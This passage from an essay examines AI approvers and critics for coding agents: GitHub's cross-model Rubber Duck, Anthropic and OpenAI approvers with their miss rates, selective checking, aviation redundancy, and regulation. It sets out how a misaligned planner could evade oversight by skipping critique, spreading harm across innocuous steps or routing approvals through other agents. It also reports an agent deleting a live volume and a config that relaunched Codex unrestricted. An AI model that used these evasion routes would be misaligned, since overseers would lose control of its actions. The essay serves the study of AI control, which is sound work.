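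The best support for this comes from GitHub, which added a critic called Rubber Duck to its coding agent, Copilot CLI. When the agent runs on a Claude model, the critic runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models, because GitHub expects a model from another developer to miss different errors. On a set of difficult programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the critic found that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs.

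The absolute gain was modest. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. GitHub didn't compare the pair with Sonnet and a second Claude model, so some of the benefit may come from having any critic at all. But GitHub markets the feature as improving results, which is what Drexler predicted. GitHub (2026) has since added Claude critics for sessions that run on GPT models.

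Rubber Duck gives advice rather than approval, though. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that the main agent decides what to do with the criticism. The main agent also usually decides when to ask for criticism, and typically doesn't for small changes. A planner that has made a mistake may well take the advice, but a misaligned one could ignore it or never ask for it.

One developer's records suggest that it can be worth paying for another company's model to review code. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) found 51 cases in which a model from OpenAI, Google or xAI had reviewed a code change after Claude. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice when a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so they still needed checking, which Claude did in paddo's setup.

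These figures are rough, as paddo says. One large change produced 12 of the 29 serious finds, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. A second review by Claude might also have caught some of them. In a separate test, however, asking Claude Opus again would probably not have helped, because it failed the same two checks in all four attempts at one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

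Some businesses now do something similar without any special product. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* that some executives use one AI to check another because validating AI output is a growing problem. She calls the practice an accident waiting to happen.

There seems to be no public example of a developer running its planner, approver and executor on three separate models, or giving a rival's model a veto over its own agent. Companies don't publish everything about their internal systems, so unpublished examples may exist. GitHub would be well placed to build such a system, since it already offers models from more than one developer and its customers wouldn't need a second contract.

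Drexler's reply is strongest where safety and quality improve together. A critic that catches ordinary bugs regularly improves the product, so a company can see what it is paying for. But an approver that stops a misaligned planner once in a million tasks makes no visible difference to the product, so a company could remove it and years might pass before anyone noticed.

### Paying only for the riskiest actions

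A developer can reserve expensive checks for a small share of actions. If a check costs 100 times as much as an ordinary action but applies to only 0.1% of actions, it adds 0.001 × 100, or 10%, to the running cost. A check at that price could include several approvers from different developers, a full comparison of two databases and perhaps a few minutes of a person's time.

However, a cheap system first has to pick out the 0.1%. The error rates and review counts that Anthropic and OpenAI published suggest how well current systems could do this. In the table, each system acts as a selector that sends actions on to a hundredfold check. Nearly all ordinary actions are harmless, so the share that Anthropic's systems would select roughly equals their false-denial rate.

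| Selector | Share of actions selected | Running cost with a hundredfold check | Real overeager actions not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 0.1% | 1.1 times | 0% |
| Anthropic's full approver | about 0.4% | about 1.4 times | 17% |
| OpenAI's sandbox boundary | 7.2% | 8.2 times | Not published |
| Anthropic's quick filter | about 8.5% | about 9.5 times | 6.6% |

Anthropic's full approver comes fairly close to the 10% figure, but it misses 17% of the overeager actions, so even a perfect check of the actions it selects wouldn't catch those. The quick filter misses fewer, but it selects so many harmless actions that a check costing 100 times as much as an ordinary action would be too expensive for most work. To keep the added cost to 10%, each check could cost only about 1.2 times as much as an ordinary action.

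Using fixed rules to choose which actions to check works better when people know in advance where the danger is. Companies already do this with money, by giving only a few employees access to the bank account and having everyone else submit requests. Likewise, if one checking program holds the only password for deleting a live database, every such deletion has to go through it.

Anthropic has built this kind of rule into its code review tools. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file in which a company sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its code, and where Claude may approve them. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest one counts. Anthropic's Claude Code team combines rules with a classifier. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the classifier determines whether a change needs approval from nobody, one person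 or two. Changes to some parts of the code, including billing and the automatic updater, always need a person's approval.

Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the team was also improving its AI reviewers and tests, so the selection of risky changes may explain little of the improvement. The total number of undone changes may not have fallen. If accepted changes had exactly doubled and the share undone had fallen by exactly 40%, the total would have risen by 20%. The count of undone changes also leaves out any harmful changes that nobody noticed.

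A selector should classify an action by its possible effects, not the effects the agent expects. The PocketOS agent wrongly assumed it was deleting a test volume, so a selector that relied on the agent's description would have treated the deletion as routine. A rule that covers every volume deletion applies regardless of the agent's assumptions. Such rules also suit payments, publishing private data and changes to the approver's own rules, which are all easy to recognise and hard to reverse.

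Selective checking is poorly suited to harm that builds up over many ordinary steps. An agent could introduce a serious flaw into a program through a series of edits, none of which looks risky enough to trigger the full check. A misaligned planner that could identify which actions receive that check would also have an incentive to use others. Selective checking therefore answers the cost objection for a short list of recognisable dangers. These may include most of what goes wrong with today's agents, but not everything a very capable planner could do.

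### What developers and users have done

AI approvers have quickly become common. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. It also stopped charging those subscribers for the tokens the approver uses. Cursor, the coding agent that PocketOS was using, now has an AI approver, which Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* is the default for new users. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review sessions accounted for most of the tokens used within OpenAI in the desktop version of Codex.

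The cost hasn't stopped these companies from using AI approvers. But in all three products, the AI replaced a person who was slower and more expensive, so its alignment tax is negative compared with waiting for that person.

Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more proposed code changes. Anthropic doesn't describe a controlled trial, and the most active programmers may have adopted auto mode first. More changes also don't necessarily mean more useful software. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, it did so by removing interruptions, so the figure is weak evidence of whether a company would add an approver to an agent that already runs without interruptions.

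Many users already run agents without approving every action. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approvals, although it calls that mode unsafe in most situations. Sixty-two percent of users have used the mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

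OpenAI saw the same behaviour. A sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent run any Python program. Trębacz and colleagues also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its restrictions off.

These users were mostly avoiding interruptions, so they might accept an approver that rarely interrupts. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing approvals altogether. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included a denial, so the approver wasn't approving everything. But Anthropic's new default doesn't apply to people who had already chosen a different one, who at most see a single prompt asking whether they want to switch. For somebody who had turned approvals off, auto mode only adds delay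 and refusals. The number of those people who switch would be a much better measure of willingness to accept the delay and refusals than the default itself.

The companies have also limited the expense and delay their approvers add. Gomes and McPeak wanted a small model because it would be fast and inexpensive, and they ran it over the same connection as the agent to avoid the delay of a separate request. Existing rules and the sandbox handle most actions, so the approver reviews only a small share. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

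OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted. Yet its approver used GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. OpenAI doesn't explain the choice, but an approver has to be quick if the agent must wait for it. If speed or price was the reason, the alignment tax made this approver weaker but didn't prevent its use. A developer under competitive pressure may be more likely to weaken an approver than to remove it, because customers would notice its absence but not a slightly higher miss rate.

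### Aviation paid for separate software

Aircraft makers have paid for far more expensive forms of independence. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight-control computer, either of which can keep the aircraft flying. Different suppliers built the two types, using different processors. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that monitors them, and the channels run separately written software, so Airbus paid for four programs when one could have been enough. If the two channels disagree by too much, the computer shuts itself off and another takes over.

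This resembles a planner and an approver with a veto, and it shows that companies will pay for diversity under some conditions. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until regulators certify it. American and European rules require that any failure that could cause a catastrophe be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours, and that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe. A crash is also public, and the manufacturer can lose orders for years afterward, so s is fairly large.

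Aviation rules set a safety target and don't require separately written software. Boeing considered having three teams write the flight-control program for its 777, but dropped the idea because the teams needed so many clarifications of the specification that they were no longer really independent. It used a single program, translated it with different compilers and ran it on three types of processor. Boeing's choice was reasonable, since Knight and Leveson's students had shown that separate teams can make the same mistakes even without talking to one another.

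Regulators also can't confirm the target by testing the finished aircraft, because by the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below one in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure. Regulators rely largely on evidence about how the manufacturer designed and checked the system. Developers of three-role designs have nothing comparable yet, because nobody has agreed on what evidence would show that a planner and an approver are independent enough.

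Diversity should be cheaper in one respect for AI than it was for Airbus, which had to pay for its extra programs to be written. Several companies have already built capable language models and sell access to them by the token, so a developer can get a second, separately developed approver the same day. The main thing missing is a regulator or customer that requires one.

### What rules and standards ask for

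Existing standards, several of which Jing lists, support separating roles much more than using separate models. The NIST rule on separation of duties predates AI agents but applies to any organisation that adopts NIST's catalogue of controls. Microsoft's guidance recommends using several agents where legal or regulatory duties require a boundary. In its example, a bank has one agent prepare transactions and another validate them, but this doesn't mean the two agents need different models.

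The AI standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, instead requires ordinary software or explicit rules, rather than the model itself, to enforce decisions about what an agent may access. An AI approver could still give an opinion under this standard, but it couldn't be the only safeguard between an agent and a live database. Fokou's and Jing's designs fit this requirement better than a product that leaves the final decision to a model.

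The law mostly requires records and human oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems must log events automatically, which helps auditors but doesn't block any action in advance. The Act requires strict separation in one case. If a system identifies somebody remotely from a face or another physical feature, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two copies of a model wouldn't meet this requirement, because the Act specifies natural persons.

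A rule that copied this wording for AI approvers and only required two systems to agree would be easy to satisfy badly. A developer could comply at little cost by running the same model twice with different prompts. Jing cites a related industry warning that separation of duties stops people from approving their own requests, but agents may be able to do so by passing requests through one another. A useful rule would have to specify a veto, bound approvals and a measured rate of joint failure, and regulators would need a way to check the measurement.

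Liability would leave the choice of design to the developer. In the earlier example, a law that raised the developer's share of the harm from 20% to 40% would make the approver worth $1.2 million to the developer, more than its $1 million cost. The developer might then find that a fixed rule and a good backup prevent most of the same harm for less, as they often would for deleted databases. Insurers could create a similar incentive by charging less to cover systems with independent approvers. But an insurer would need to know how much an independent approver reduces claims, and the miss rates developers publish are for single approvers, not for how often the agent and its approver fail together.
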